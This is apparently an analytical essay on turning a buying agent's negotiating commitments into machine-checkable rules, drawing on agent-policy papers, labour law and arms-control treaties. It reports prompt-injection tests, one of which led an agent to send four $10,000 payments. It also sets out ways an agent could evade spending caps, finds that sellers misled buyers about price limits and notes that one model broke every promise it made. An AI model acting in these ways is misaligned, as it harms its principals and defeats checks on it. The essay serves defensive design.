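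Each confirmation also covers only one attempt. In one trial, a customer approved a booking, the booking failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again without asking. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation. Yu and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that an agent that keeps retrying can drift far from what the customer approved.

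The same principle suits a supplier, because a buying agent should not be able to lift its own price cap by writing that the supplier agreed to an exception. But accepting what the user says, the other half of the principle, needs more care in a bargain. A customer's "yes" is enough to establish consent, whereas a supplier's message "our cost is 100" establishes only that the supplier wrote it, and the supplier has a reason to exaggerate.

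Tool results can also cause the gate to make errors. One rule for a banking agent allows payments to anyone whom the user has named or who appears in the account's transaction history. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could get into that history by sending the account an unrequested payment.

A predicate can also test less than its name implies. Another of the banking rules uses the predicate `action_requested_by_user`, which counts any payment to a known payee as requested. In a test with planted instructions, one agent sent four payments of $10,000 to a known payee, although the user had only asked a question. Yu and colleagues printed every rule they enforced but kept the predicates' code private. A supplier who received rules in this form would know each predicate's name but not what it tests.

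### How much the rules reduced violations

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. They measured violations against a separate, handwritten set of rules to avoid grading the gate by its own. The table shows the share of state-changing calls, such as bookings and refunds, that broke one of the handwritten rules.

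| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
| Retail | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |

The size of the drop depends on how one reads the confirmation clause. In many of the original violations, the agent made a second change after only one "yes". If one "yes" covers everything the agent has just announced, the airline violation rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6% and the retail rate from 13.6% to 5.3%.

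The gated airline agent also made only a third as many changes, because the gate refused 226 attempts. The agent still completed 47.6% of tasks, compared with 39.2% without the gate. That difference could be due to chance, but the gated agent was significantly more likely to succeed two, three or four times in a row on the same task. The gate made no significant difference to task completion in retail.

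Most of the remaining violations came from gaps in the rules. In retail, 21 of the 40 fell under two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. The compiler found rules in only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retail policy's 12. Nothing at run time reveals that a rule is missing, so someone has to compare the finished rules with the original text, clause by clause.

Some rules blocked actions that the policy allows. For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule against every change to such a booking, including cabin upgrades, which another part of the policy permits. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake.

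Yu and colleagues exclude policies about what an agent may say, because their gate governs only tool calls. They also assume that a written policy already exists and that tools return structured results. Of these limits, the exclusion of text matters most for a negotiator, who works largely through messages. In one of their tests, planted text contained an instruction for an AI travel agent to recommend a particular hotel. The attack sometimes succeeded, and the gate could not block it because it required no tool call.

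Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, also compile a written policy into rules, in this case for voice assistants in cars, and their system has a related limit. Its code can check that the assistant asked the driver a question and received a "yes", but not whether the assistant should have asked. The system succeeded in all three attempts on 7 of 10 tasks that tested whether the assistant would admit to missing capabilities instead of inventing results, but on only 4 of 10 tasks with ambiguous requests. The compiler also drops the executable form of a rule when it can't validate the arguments of the action the rule requires, leaving the rule as advice only. A supplier should therefore check which of the rules it is shown can block an action.

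### The semantic gap inside a rule

Even a rule that looks precise may need interpretation. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe FORGE, which checks each action against rules in Datalog, a logic-based language for querying databases. They had a language model translate the τ²-bench airline policy into Datalog five times, then tested each translation five times on each of three tasks that had not been used to build it. Two of the translations succeeded in every trial, as did a hand-written version, while the worst failed 5 of its 15 trials.

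Seven of the eight failures, over all five translations, came from one task in which the rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. The policy lets a customer cancel on any of several grounds, but the faulty translations made one part of one ground compulsory for everybody. In simplified form:

```
policy:       allow if  booked within the last 24 hours
                    or  the airline cancelled the flight
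                    or  business class
                    or  (insured and the reason is covered)

translation:  allow only if  the reason is covered
                        and  the other conditions hold
```

Whether "the reason is covered" depends on what the customer meant, but a predicate judged this from the customer's words and did not recognise the phrasing in this task. A similar predicate in the hand-written rules failed on the same phrasing but did no harm, because the customer could qualify on another ground. In the faulty translations, this failure could decide the case. Some translations also blocked legitimate requests by requiring the customer's latest message to confirm the cancellation.

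The harm from an unreliable predicate therefore depends on both its error rate and its position in the rule. A builder can sometimes limit the harm by making the predicate one of several ways to satisfy a condition. This doesn't work for commitment (e), never conceding to a threat, because that rule depends entirely on whether a message is a threat.

FORGE tested the translations before using them, revising each one until it agreed with a language model judge on every decision in a set of recorded conversations. But the recordings contained only three attempted cancellations, and the judge considered all three to be violations, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have passed. The translator and the judge also used the same underlying model, so they could share a misreading. A test set for a bargaining checker needs permitted actions close to each limit as well as forbidden ones.

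### Customer service and coding are not bargaining

All of these policies come from customer service, office tasks, cars and software projects, and none of the agents was bargaining, which limits how much a supplier can learn from the numbers. An airline wants its agent to follow its policy, and the agents in τ²-bench broke the rules mostly by skipping a step. A manufacturer may gain by breaking its promise, so its agent may have a reason to search for gaps in the rules. The 2.6% violation rate doesn't measure how well the rules would withstand that search. The rate also depends heavily on the requirement to get the customer's confirmation, which accounted for 61% of the gate's refusals in the airline tests and has no counterpart among the six commitments. The findings about defective translations probably apply better to bargaining, because they concern how prose is turned into rules and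 not the agent's motives.

The evidence closest to purchasing is a simulation in *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which ran an artificial procurement task 50 times with different random seeds. Runtime checks prevented every violation of a hard limit when the predicates were exact. When Besanson added errors to the predicates and the enforcement, the remaining violations increased with the error rate. Besanson presents this as a test of the architecture, not an estimate of how real procurement would go.

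### Rules for the price cap and the monthly limit

Commitments (a) and (b) need no predicates about meaning, so their rules can be short. In this version, every `require` line is a precondition, and the checker blocks the bid if the line's test fails or the data for it is missing.

```
on bid b:
    require b.supplier is on the supplier list
    require b.unit_price > 0 and b.quantity > 0

    # (a) "never bid above 110"
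    require b.unit_price <= 110

    # (b) "never spend more than 50,000 a month
    #      with one supplier"
    value     = b.unit_price * b.quantity
    committed = accepted[b.supplier, this_month]
                + open[b.supplier]
    require committed + value <= 50000

    add value to open[b.supplier]
    send b

when the supplier accepts b:
    move its value from open[b.supplier]
    to accepted[b.supplier, this_month]

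when the supplier rejects b, or b expires:
    subtract its value from open[b.supplier]
```

Suppose the manufacturer has already accepted orders worth 31,000 with supplier S-14 this month and has no open bids. The agent first bids 112 for 150 units. It then decides to buy 200 units at 108, which would cost 21,600 and take the month's total to 52,600. It splits the order into two bids for 100 units each to get around the limit.

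| Bid to S-14 | Committed before | Total with this bid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 units at 112 | 31,000 | 47,800 | Blocked by (a) |
| 100 units at 108 | 31,000 | 41,800 | Sent |
| 100 units at 108, a minute later | 41,800 | 52,600 | Blocked by (b) |

The third bid fails because open bids count as money already spent. The banking rules in NOMOS kept no running total, so they stopped an attacker's plan to split $30,000 into three transfers only because the payee was unknown.

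A spending cap also has to add the proposed order to the total before testing it against the limit. FORGE has a similar rule for coding agents, which adds up the lines of code changed since the last security scan and blocks further edits once the total exceeds 1,000. That rule tests the total before adding the new edit, so one large edit can overshoot the limit. This is acceptable for a reminder to run a scan, but not for a spending cap. Palumbo and colleagues note that Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so a builder who uses it has to track the months separately.

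An agent could still evade both rules through details that the fields don't record. A bid of 108 with a separate handling fee of 6 per unit would pass rule (a), although the manufacturer would pay 114. Either the bid format should have no place for extra charges, or the rule should add them to the price. Rule (b) has the same weakness if S-14 sells through a sister company with its own identifier. Catching this requires a list of affiliated companies, which someone must maintain and the supplier must be able to read.

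Haggling also complicates (b), because each new bid usually replaces the last. Suppose the agent bids 100, 104 and then 108 for the same 150 units. If every bid counted until the end of the month, the three would use up 46,800 of the limit, although the manufacturer wants to buy only once. The rule has to stop counting bids that are no longer open, but it shouldn't rely on the agent to say which ones those are, since the supplier might still accept them. In the version above, a bid stops counting only when the supplier rejects it or when it reaches the expiry date written in it.

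Subtracting released bids lowers a total, as a refund does, and so takes the rule outside the restricted language that Ray showed to be analysable. A stricter design would allow only one open bid per supplier at a time. The checker could then store that bid's value separately, and the total of accepted orders would only go up. But the manufacturer would have to finish bargaining over one part before bidding on another from the same supplier.

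## Restating a commitment so that rules can check it

The price cap and the monthly limit could be written as short rules because a bid's fields and the purchase record contain almost everything those rules need. Neither source records whether a negotiator sincerely intends to agree, as commitment (f) requires. The manufacturer can instead replace that commitment with a promise of visible conduct that a sincere negotiator would mostly show anyway, and let the rules check that conduct. Computer scientists, labour lawyers and arms-control negotiators have all made this kind of substitution, and each group gave something up in doing so.

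### Message standards based on beliefs and intentions

In the 1990s, several groups wrote standard message languages so that software agents from different companies could understand one another. An industry body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) wrote one that defined messages by the sender's state of mind. An agent that sent an "inform" message, for example, complied with the standard only if it believed what the message stated.

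Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, argues, as he had the year before, that a standard based on definitions of this kind is of little use unless somebody can test whether a program meets it. Testing the format of a message is easy. But nobody knew how to attribute FIPA's beliefs and intentions to an arbitrary program, so nobody could show whether a program obeyed the standard. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, give the example of old software inside a wrapper that sends standard messages. No definition settles when the old software believes something. A supplier who receives messages from a language model has much the same problem.

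Both papers offer a fix. Wooldridge replaces belief with a kind of knowledge defined only in terms of a program's states. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation in which the agent's internal state would be the same. He illustrates this with an eight-line program that sets x to 5, promises not to announce "x is above 6" until x equals 7, counts upwards, and then makes the announcement. Anyone with the code can prove line by line that the program keeps its promise. Vieira and colleagues define messages for agents written in AgentSpeak, a programming language in which the agent's beliefs and plans are explicit data.

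These repairs work only on code that someone can read and reason about, so they can't be used on the buyer's network. Another problem with Wooldridge's repair is that it covers what an agent knows, whereas (f) concerns what the agent intends.

### Two buyers with the same record and different intentions

A formal definition of intention shows why more data about the buyer's conduct would not settle the matter. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define it by a comparison. Suppose an agent does *a* in order to affect some outcome. If that outcome were going to turn out the same way regardless, the agent would lose its reason for doing *a*. In simplified form, with EU for expected utility:

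```
An agent intends to affect the outcomes O by doing a
if O is part of a smallest set O′ such that,
for some alternative action a′:

  EU(a)  ≤  EU(a′, with O′ turning out as if the agent had done a)
```

"Smallest" means that dropping any outcome from O′ would break the inequality. To intend one particular result, such as a signed contract, the agent must also consider that result possible and like no other possible result better.

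The two buyers ask supplier S-14 for its best price on 150 units. Asking takes each of them time worth 1. The sincere buyer sees a 50% chance that asking will lead to a contract worth 10 to it. The other buyer has settled on a rival supplier and sees a 50% chance that S-14's quote will get the rival to cut its price, which would also be worth 10.

| Expected utility | Sincere buyer | Quote-seeking buyer |
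|---|---|---|
| Ask | 4 | 4 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Stay silent, with the S-14 contract turning out as if it had asked | 5 | 0 |
| Stay silent, with the rival's price turning out as if it had asked | 0 | 5 |

Under the definition, the sincere buyer intends to affect the contract with S-14, and the quote-seeking buyer intends to affect the rival's price. Both gain 4 by asking, so both ask, and the record contains the same message either way. The buyers differ only in the last two rows, which describe situations that never happen. Like the promise about the confidential cost file, this one depends on comparing runs, but a negotiation has only one.

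Someone with a copy of the agent could stage the missing situations. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) uses a similar definition to infer the intentions of language models and other learning agents from their behaviour. But such trials can't detect a plan known only to the manufacturer's head office. The manufacturer could choose the rival, tell its agent nothing, and let it bargain sincerely with S-14. Even a perfect reading of the agent's network would then fail to show that the negotiation was a sham from the start.

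### Defining messages by the commitments they create

Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, starts from the observation that communication is public. A person who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whatever they had in mind. He therefore defines each message by the commitments it creates between the parties. A commitment in his notation names a debtor, a creditor, the group or institution in which it arises, and a condition that the debtor must make true. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, describe how an offer and its acceptance work on this approach. With the supplier's part and a price of 108, the record would grow like this:

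```
S-14 offers 150 units at 108
    C(S-14, buyer, market, deliver if the buyer accepts)

buyer accepts
    C(S-14, buyer, market, deliver)
    C(buyer, S-14, market, pay 16,200)
```

An observer who sees the messages but has no access to either agent can keep this list, cross off each commitment when the debtor fulfils it, and identify those the debtor has broken. However, the parties must agree on what each kind of message commits them to. Chopra and colleagues note that "quote" can mean either an offer to sell or the last price on an exchange, and a buyer who accepts the second kind of quote has not bought anything.

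Singh keeps sincerity as part of what a promise means. The sender is answerable for three claims: that the promised thing will happen, that the sender intends to do it, and that the sender is able to bring it about. The receiver may challenge any of them. An insincere sender might, for instance, reveal itself through a contradiction. But Singh concedes that nobody can reliably establish what an agent intends without strong assumptions about its design, and he concludes that this part of the meaning is unusable between strangers. His approach makes the buyer answerable for its intentions but gives the supplier no way to check them. The supplier can check the buyer against whatever obligations the market's rules attach to its message. If a request for a price committed the buyer to answer the resulting offer within two days, the supplier could hold the buyer to that deadline.

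### Good faith in American labour law

American employers have had to bargain in good faith with their workers' unions since 1935, so the National Labor Relations Board and the courts have long experience of judging something close to (f). The statute requires the two sides to meet at reasonable times and confer in good faith, but neither has to accept a proposal or make a concession. An employer can therefore refuse every demand and still comply, so the absence of a deal does not prove bad faith.

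The law handles this difficulty in two ways, the first of which is to treat some acts as violations in themselves. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), an employer changed its sick-leave rules and raised wages while still negotiating both with the union, including through automatic increases more generous than any it had offered the union. The Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board could find a violation without finding that the employer had bargained in bad faith overall. An employer that changes a term on its own during negotiations has in effect refused to negotiate about that term, whatever its motives.

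For everything else, the Board looks at the whole course of conduct. In *Atlanta Hilton and Tower* (1984), it listed signs of bad faith that include delaying tactics, unreasonable demands, arbitrary scheduling of meetings, attempts to bypass the union, and withdrawal of terms already agreed. Each sign is observable, but none is conclusive alone. A program could count delays and withdrawals, but a judge, human or AI, would have to decide whether together they show that the bargaining was a sham.

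Even the fixed rule from *Katz* has an exception that needs judgement. Once talks reach a genuine deadlock, an employer may impose the terms it had already offered. To decide whether a deadlock is genuine, the Board considers, among other things, whether the parties bargained in good faith, how long they have talked, and how important the disputed issue is. The exception therefore requires a judgement about good faith that the rule otherwise avoids, so a builder who borrows the rule for a checker should leave the exception out or replace it with a condition as plain as a date.

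The legal rule also depended on its setting. An employer and a union deal with each other for years over the same wages, so a change made without telling the union does obvious damage. Buyers and suppliers normally expect each other to shop around, so they would have to choose for themselves which acts count as violations.

### Limits that both sides can recognise

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling explained why such acts should be easy to name, using the example of the Second World War armies that refrained from using poison gas against each other. Both sides can recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and in what circumstances, and they might disagree on the answers. A side that slightly crosses a vague limit can also deny having crossed it, and then there is no obvious place to stop.

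A buyer and a supplier can talk, so they can agree on finer limits than two armies could, but both must still be able to recognise a breach. "Reply within two working days" is easier to check than "reply promptly", because the two sides could disagree about what counts as prompt. "Never lower a bid" is cruder than "never lower a bid without good reason", but the supplier can tell at once whether the buyer has kept to it.

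The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, shows how to limit something that can't be observed directly. The treaty limited missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target. Satellites could photograph a launcher but couldn't count the warheads inside, so the negotiators agreed to count by type. Once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The negotiators also agreed to count all 180 launchers at two Soviet sites, Derazhnya and Pervomaisk, as holding multiple-warhead missiles, although some held single-warhead missiles. This used up part of the Soviet Union's allowance on weapons it did not have, but it meant that nobody had to look inside a silo to make the count.

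The treaty allowed two versions of an aircraft to count differently only if they had *functionally related observable differences*, meaning visible features that showed whether the aircraft could perform a heavy bomber's mission. A painted stripe is visible but would not qualify, because a crew could add one to a bomber overnight. The same test applies to the promises that might stand in for sincerity. A polite reply fails it, since an insincere buyer can send one without giving anything up. A better substitute is something that an insincere buyer would have to make a real sacrifice to do.

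### What happened when agents wrote their own terms

Few bargaining agents could restate their commitments if doing so required a treaty conference every time. The board-game experiment by Wyse and colleagues tested whether language models can do it themselves. Each player earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip left over, and is told to care only about its own score. Before the first move, the players have up to eight turns to negotiate a contract.

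A coded contract replaces a general promise to help with a list of promised chips, square by square. In one sample negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, a player offered a red chip for a square that was blue. Its partner found the mistake in the list and refused to sign until the list covered the red squares on the partner's own route. If they had only promised to "help each other across", they would not have found the error until one of them was stuck. A giver who cannot supply a promised chip scores zero, so the players also had a reason to promise only what they could deliver.

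Wyse and colleagues compared this with the same kind of agreement left in prose, and with a results-based contract, under which a player who reaches the goal hands over an agreed number of points. The table gives averages over six models and all 80 boards, including boards where neither player needs help.

| Contract | Both players finished | Share of the best possible joint score | Negotiations that produced a contract |
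|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 77% | – |
| Points for finishing | 62% | 78% | 92% |
| Squares, in code | 79% | 89% | 80% |
| Squares, in prose | 57% | 75% | 87% |

The gain from coded contracts came almost entirely from three models. The share of games in which both players finished rose from 43% to 76% for GPT-4.1, from 44% to 80% for Qwen-3-235B, and from 26% to 68% for Qwen-3-30B. For the other three models, the share was already at least 71% without a contract and changed by at most four points with a coded one. Prose contracts lowered it from 95% to 62% for one of these models, LLaMA Maverick.

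Misreading by the judge model doesn't seem to explain the weak results for prose. Among 1,155 moves the judge approved under prose contracts, Wyse and colleagues found three mistakes, each a confusion between neighbouring squares. They report no such check of the moves it refused. They attribute the weak results to prose contracts making players complacent. On boards where both players needed help, players who declined a further trade cited the contract as their reason 94% of the time under prose contracts, compared with 74% under coded ones. That confidence was misplaced, because the contracts covered on average only 1.3 of the two squares each player needed. Restated promises often have gaps like this, and the parties need to know where the gaps are.

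The clearest case for coded contracts came from pairing GPT-4.1, which usually keeps its word, with Qwen-3-30B, which doesn't. When GPT-4.1 moved first on boards where each model needed the other, Qwen kept none of its 31 promises, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0 of about 70 possible points. GPT-4.1 averaged 23 points with a prose contract and 54 with a coded one, which moved the chips without relying on Qwen to keep its word.

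Rewarding results did much less to prevent broken promises. Players with a points contract still broke 30% of their promises during the game, compared with 32% without a contract. A share of the partner's prize gave them some reason to help, but didn't oblige them to supply any particular chip.

### Checking after the fact

A promise can also be restated so that it can be enforced after a breach, rather than by a program that blocks actions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study *ex post verifiable* commitments, promises about behaviour whose breach other players or an outside observer can detect by watching what happens. Courts can enforce such promises through contracts, and so can the prospect of a ruined reputation. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that such verifiability is close to necessary for any outside enforcement, since a court can't punish a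 breach that nobody can establish.

Checking afterwards widens the range of usable promises. A filter can't stop a deadline from passing, but anyone with a dated record can see that it passed. It also allows promises that depend on chance. Sauerberg and Oesterheld imagine two countries in a dispute over a newly ice-free seaway. Each can claim the disputed part by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy, and if both send navies, they go to war. Instead, the countries agree in advance on a real-world outcome, or a lottery over several, for each pair of choices. They then write their choices on paper, reveal them together, and carry out what they agreed. Cryptographic coin flips let both sides confirm that the lottery was fair.

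| Choices | Payoffs if played for real | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One navy, one announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both navies | −10, −10 | −5.5, −5.5 |

Neither country does worse in any row, and at least one does better. The argument assumes that the countries would make the same choices in the paper game as they would have made at sea, which is plausible if the paper game is a rescaled copy of the real one. The printed figures differ slightly from an exact rescaling. The scaling that fits the other rows would turn −10 into −4, and an even chance of joint diplomacy or war would yield exactly that value.

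An observer checks the papers, the coin flips and what the countries do next, and doesn't need to know why either country chose as it did. Sauerberg and Oesterheld contrast this with earlier proposals in which a player gives its representative altered goals. Making those proposals credible requires seeing how the representative decides, and the same requirement makes (f) uncheckable.

### Sincere negotiation as three rules

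The manufacturer could replace (f) with three promises to any supplier with whom it is negotiating:

- (f1) It will answer every priced offer within two working days, by accepting it, making a priced counter-bid, or rejecting it and naming the term it objects to.
- (f2) It will never lower a bid for a part during the negotiation.
- (f3) It will not order the part from anyone else without giving two working days' notice.

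The first two correspond to signs of bad faith on the Labor Board's list, namely delay and retreat from earlier positions. The notice rule is a milder relative of *Katz*, since a buyer that orders elsewhere during talks has settled on its own the matter under negotiation. In the notation used for the price cap, the rules look like this:

```
# (f1) checked afterwards
on offer o from a supplier:
    due[o] = time o entered the shared log + 2 working days
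    if the log has no answer to o by due[o]:
        record a breach

# (f2) blocked
on bid b:
    require b.unit_price >= highest_bid[b.supplier, b.part]

# (f3) blocked
on order r:
    for every other supplier s in open talks about r.part:
        require notice[s, r.part] is at least 2 working days old
```

The highest bid starts at zero. It doesn't depend on quantity, because otherwise the agent could lower its bid from 104 to 95 by asking for 151 units instead of 150. As a result, the agent can't seek a discount for a larger order once it has made a bid.

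Rule (f1) uses a shared log because of a problem that Chopra and colleagues describe. A seller who is still waiting for a payment can't tell whether the buyer never sent it or the network lost it. An agent waiting for a reply has the same problem. If both sides write to one log, or a marketplace keeps it for them, neither can dispute the time of each message. The option to reject prevents a conflict with the other commitments. An agent that has reached its cap of 110, or used up its monthly budget, could not obey a rule that always required a better bid.

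An insincere buyer can pass all three rules. Suppose the manufacturer has chosen a rival of S-14 that charges 106, and wants a quote from S-14 to bring the rival's price down. S-14's cost is 100.

| Working day | Buyer | S-14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bids 90 for 150 units | Offers 112 |
| 3 | Bids 92 | Offers 107 |
| 5 | Rejects 107 on price and gives notice | Makes a last offer of 104 |
| 7 | Rejects 104 on price and orders from the rival | |

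Every reply arrives on time, the bids only go up, and the order comes after two days' notice. On day 6, the buyer telephones the rival, mentions the offer of 104, and gets a price of 103. The buyer saves 3 on each of 150 units, or 450 in total, and S-14 has spent a week on a sale that was never available. The notice rule even helped the buyer, because it prompted S-14 to name its best price.

Rule (f2) can also block a sincere buyer. Suppose that the manufacturer bids 104 and S-14, whose cost this time is 90, asks for 108. The bid expires unanswered. Then the manufacturer's own customer lowers the price it will pay, which reduces the part's value to the manufacturer from 120 to 102. The manufacturer would still pay 101, and both sides would gain at that price, but rule (f2) blocks the bid. If talks end there, the two sides lose a combined gain of 12 a unit, or 1,800 in total. An exception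 for changed circumstances would save this deal, but somebody would have to judge whether circumstances had really changed, and a buyer with no intention to agree could always find a change to cite.

### When the loss is worth accepting

The supplier should compare the three rules with a promise of sincerity, which can't be enforced and which an insincere buyer can easily make. The rules at least protect the supplier from a buyer that stops replying, lowers its bid when the supplier lowers its price, or places the order elsewhere without warning. If sham talks hurt the supplier mainly in these ways, it is better off with the rules than with the promise.

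The manufacturer has to weigh the sincere deals that rule (f2) will block. If a fall in value like the one above spoils one negotiation in fifty, the rule costs the two sides an average of 36 per negotiation, or 0.24 a unit. A supplier that trusts the process might easily cut its quote by more than that. In a market where prices swing from day to day, the rule would block sincere bids much more often, and the manufacturer would do better to leave it out.

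Neither calculation helps against the patient buyer who follows every rule, because all three rules are more like the painted stripe than the bomb bay, and a buyer can follow them without intending to order. A cash deposit would be harder to fake. Suppose the manufacturer deposits 500 before talks begin and forfeits it if they end without an order. A buyer who only wanted a quote would then lose 500 to save 450. A sincere buyer who reaches agreement four times in five would lose an average of 100 per negotiation, which it can afford if a typical deal at 105 brings it 15 on each of 150 units, or 2,250 in total.

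Experiments give some reason to expect AI agents to respond to such terms. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others. Without any added arrangement, the models consistently chose the selfish action. The two most effective remedies were contracts that attach payments to particular actions and a mediator to whom players could delegate their choice. The actions in these games are plainly defined, as the end of a negotiation without an order would be.

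The forfeited deposit should go to a third party with no stake in the talks, because a supplier who received it could earn 500 by making offers that nobody would accept. The deposit also makes walking away more expensive for a sincere buyer, and a supplier who knows this can hold out for a higher price. The price cap limits how much higher, since the agent can't pay more than 110 however much it stands to forfeit. The deposit also has to grow with the order, because 500 deters only a buyer with less than 500 to gain, and a price cut of 3 per unit on an order of 5,000 units is worth 15,000.

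Sometimes the supplier would lose far more than a week of haggling if the buyer were insincere, for example when it turns away other customers to keep a production line free. The three rules would let a sham buyer waste that capacity, and a deposit large enough to cover the loss might also deter sincere buyers. In such cases, the supplier should charge for the reservation. The checker can then verify whether the buyer has paid instead of having to judge the buyer's intentions.

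## Commitments about outcomes: estimating what the checker cannot see

Charging for a reservation protects the supplier from one kind of loss. Commitment (d) goes further and promises the supplier at least 40% of the gains at whatever price the two sides reach. Because the bid's fields don't include the supplier's cost, the checker needs a *state estimator*, a component that infers a fact the checker cannot observe.

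### The lowest price that keeps the promise

With the part worth 120 to the manufacturer, a supplier's cost of c and a price of p, the promise sets a minimum price:

```
p − c  ≥  0.4 × (120 − c)
p      ≥  0.6c + 48
```

The bid does not show whether the supplier's cost is 80 or 88. If it is 80, the lowest compliant price is 96, which gives the supplier 16 of the 40 in gains, or 40%. If it is 88, the same price leaves the supplier only 8 of 32, or 25%.

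If the checker has only a range for the cost, 80 to 88, it must use 88 and require a price of 100.8 to be sure the promise is kept. This guarantee costs the manufacturer up to 4.8 a unit, or 720 on an order of 150.

Uncertainty can also end the negotiation. The price cap of 110 leaves room only for costs up to about 103. If the checker can't rule out a cost of 104, commitments (a) and (d) together block every bid, even if the supplier's cost is actually 80.

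### Each side wants a different estimate

The checker could ask the supplier for its cost, but the supplier benefits from overstating it. A supplier with a cost of 80 that claims 100 raises the minimum price from 96 to 108 and collects 70% of the true gains. The manufacturer knows what the part is worth to it, which the supplier doesn't, and benefits from understating that value. If it tells the checker 110 instead of 120, the minimum price falls to 92 and the supplier gets only 30%. The two sides are therefore also bargaining over the estimate.

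AI sellers do mislead buyers about their limits. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five language models haggle over goods such as rice and soap. A judge model scored their honesty about their own limit price from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). When only the seller knew both limits, sellers averaged between 1.04 and 1.25, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one negotiation, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller stated a minimum price about $1 above its real one. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as a seller lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72. A second judge model gave somewhat different scores but ranked the experiments almost identically.

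A better method of asking has limitations too. As Miceli-Barone and colleagues note, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides have private limits, no trading procedure can in general make honesty the best strategy for both sides, leave nobody worse off and complete every worthwhile trade, all at once.

Alternatively, an estimator could infer the supplier's cost from how it bargains. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents guessed their partners' preferences better than chance from conversation alone, but were much more accurate when told those preferences. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked such guesses against the limit price, urgency and bargaining stance they had set for simulated traders. The leading models closed nearly all possible deals but differed in how accurately they judged the other side. A builder could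 test a cost estimator on a simulator like this, though real suppliers may not bargain like simulated ones.

A supplier willing to prove its cost would still have to decide who should see the proof. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) varied what bargaining models knew about each other. When buyers made a single offer and GPT-5.1 sellers responded, the sellers received 27.4% of the gains if both sides knew only whether a deal was possible, but 0.4% if both knew the exact cost and value. Longer talks made the split more even for several models, including Claude Opus 5.5. But with six messages and full information, Grok 4.7 sellers still received 17.4% when the buyer moved first.

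The supplier would therefore do better to show its cost to the checker and not to the buying agent. Even then, the agent can infer the cost from the checker's refusals. If it bids 94, 95 and 96, and the checker allows only the last, the agent can infer that the checker is using a cost between about 78 and 80. The minimum price still protects the supplier in this negotiation, but the manufacturer could use the estimate in a later one where it has made no such promise. Limiting the number of refused bids would reduce how much the agent can learn.

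### From possible costs to probable ones

The original shield for learning agents needed an accurate label for the current state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) removes that requirement by combining a shield with a state estimator. The estimator uses the history of actions and observations to list the states the world could be in, and the shield allows only actions that are safe in all of them. The paper points out that an estimator can't ensure safety alone, because it uses only past actions and observations and doesn't predict what an action will lead to.

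Their estimator doesn't track how likely each state is. For commitment (d), a one-in-a-thousand chance that the cost is 104 would count as much as an even chance, and the checker would block every bid.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, keep the probabilities. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of acting without seeing the true state.) Their shield is for agents that rely on an error-prone component, such as a neural network that reads a camera image. It works as follows:

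1. The designers collect cases in which they know the true state, and count how often the component gives each reading in each state.
2. They put a *Clopper–Pearson interval* around each of these rates. This is a range, calculated from the counts, that contains the true rate with at least a chosen confidence, however small the sample.
3. At run time, the shield keeps track of its *belief*, the probability of each possible state, and updates it after every action and reading. Because the error rates are ranges, many beliefs fit the same history. The exact set of these beliefs is too complicated to compute, so the shield uses a larger and simpler set that contains it.
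4. A separate shield, designed as if the agent could see perfectly, lists the safe actions for each state. The new shield admits an action only if the probability that it is on the list is at least a threshold, β, under every belief in the set.

Their worked example has two states and carries over to the supplier with only the labels changed. Suppose the cost is either 80 or 88, and the checker begins with a probability between 40% and 60% that it is 80. An estimator reads the supplier's messages and reports "low". It gives that reading for 70–90% of suppliers whose cost is 80 and for 20–40% of those whose cost is 88. The probability that the cost is 80 now lies between these limits:

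```
lowest:    0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)  =  0.54
highest:   0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2)  =  0.87
```

A bid of 96 keeps the promise only if the cost is 80, and the shield uses the lower figure. It allows the bid if β is 0.5 and blocks it if β is 0.6. A bid of 100.8 keeps the promise at either cost, so the shield always allows it.

The ranges narrow with more labelled data. If the estimator correctly identifies 16 of 20 suppliers known to have low costs, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 56% to 94%. With 80 correct out of 100, it runs from 71% to 87%. Each labelled case is a negotiation in which somebody later learned the supplier's true cost, and few companies will have hundreds of those.

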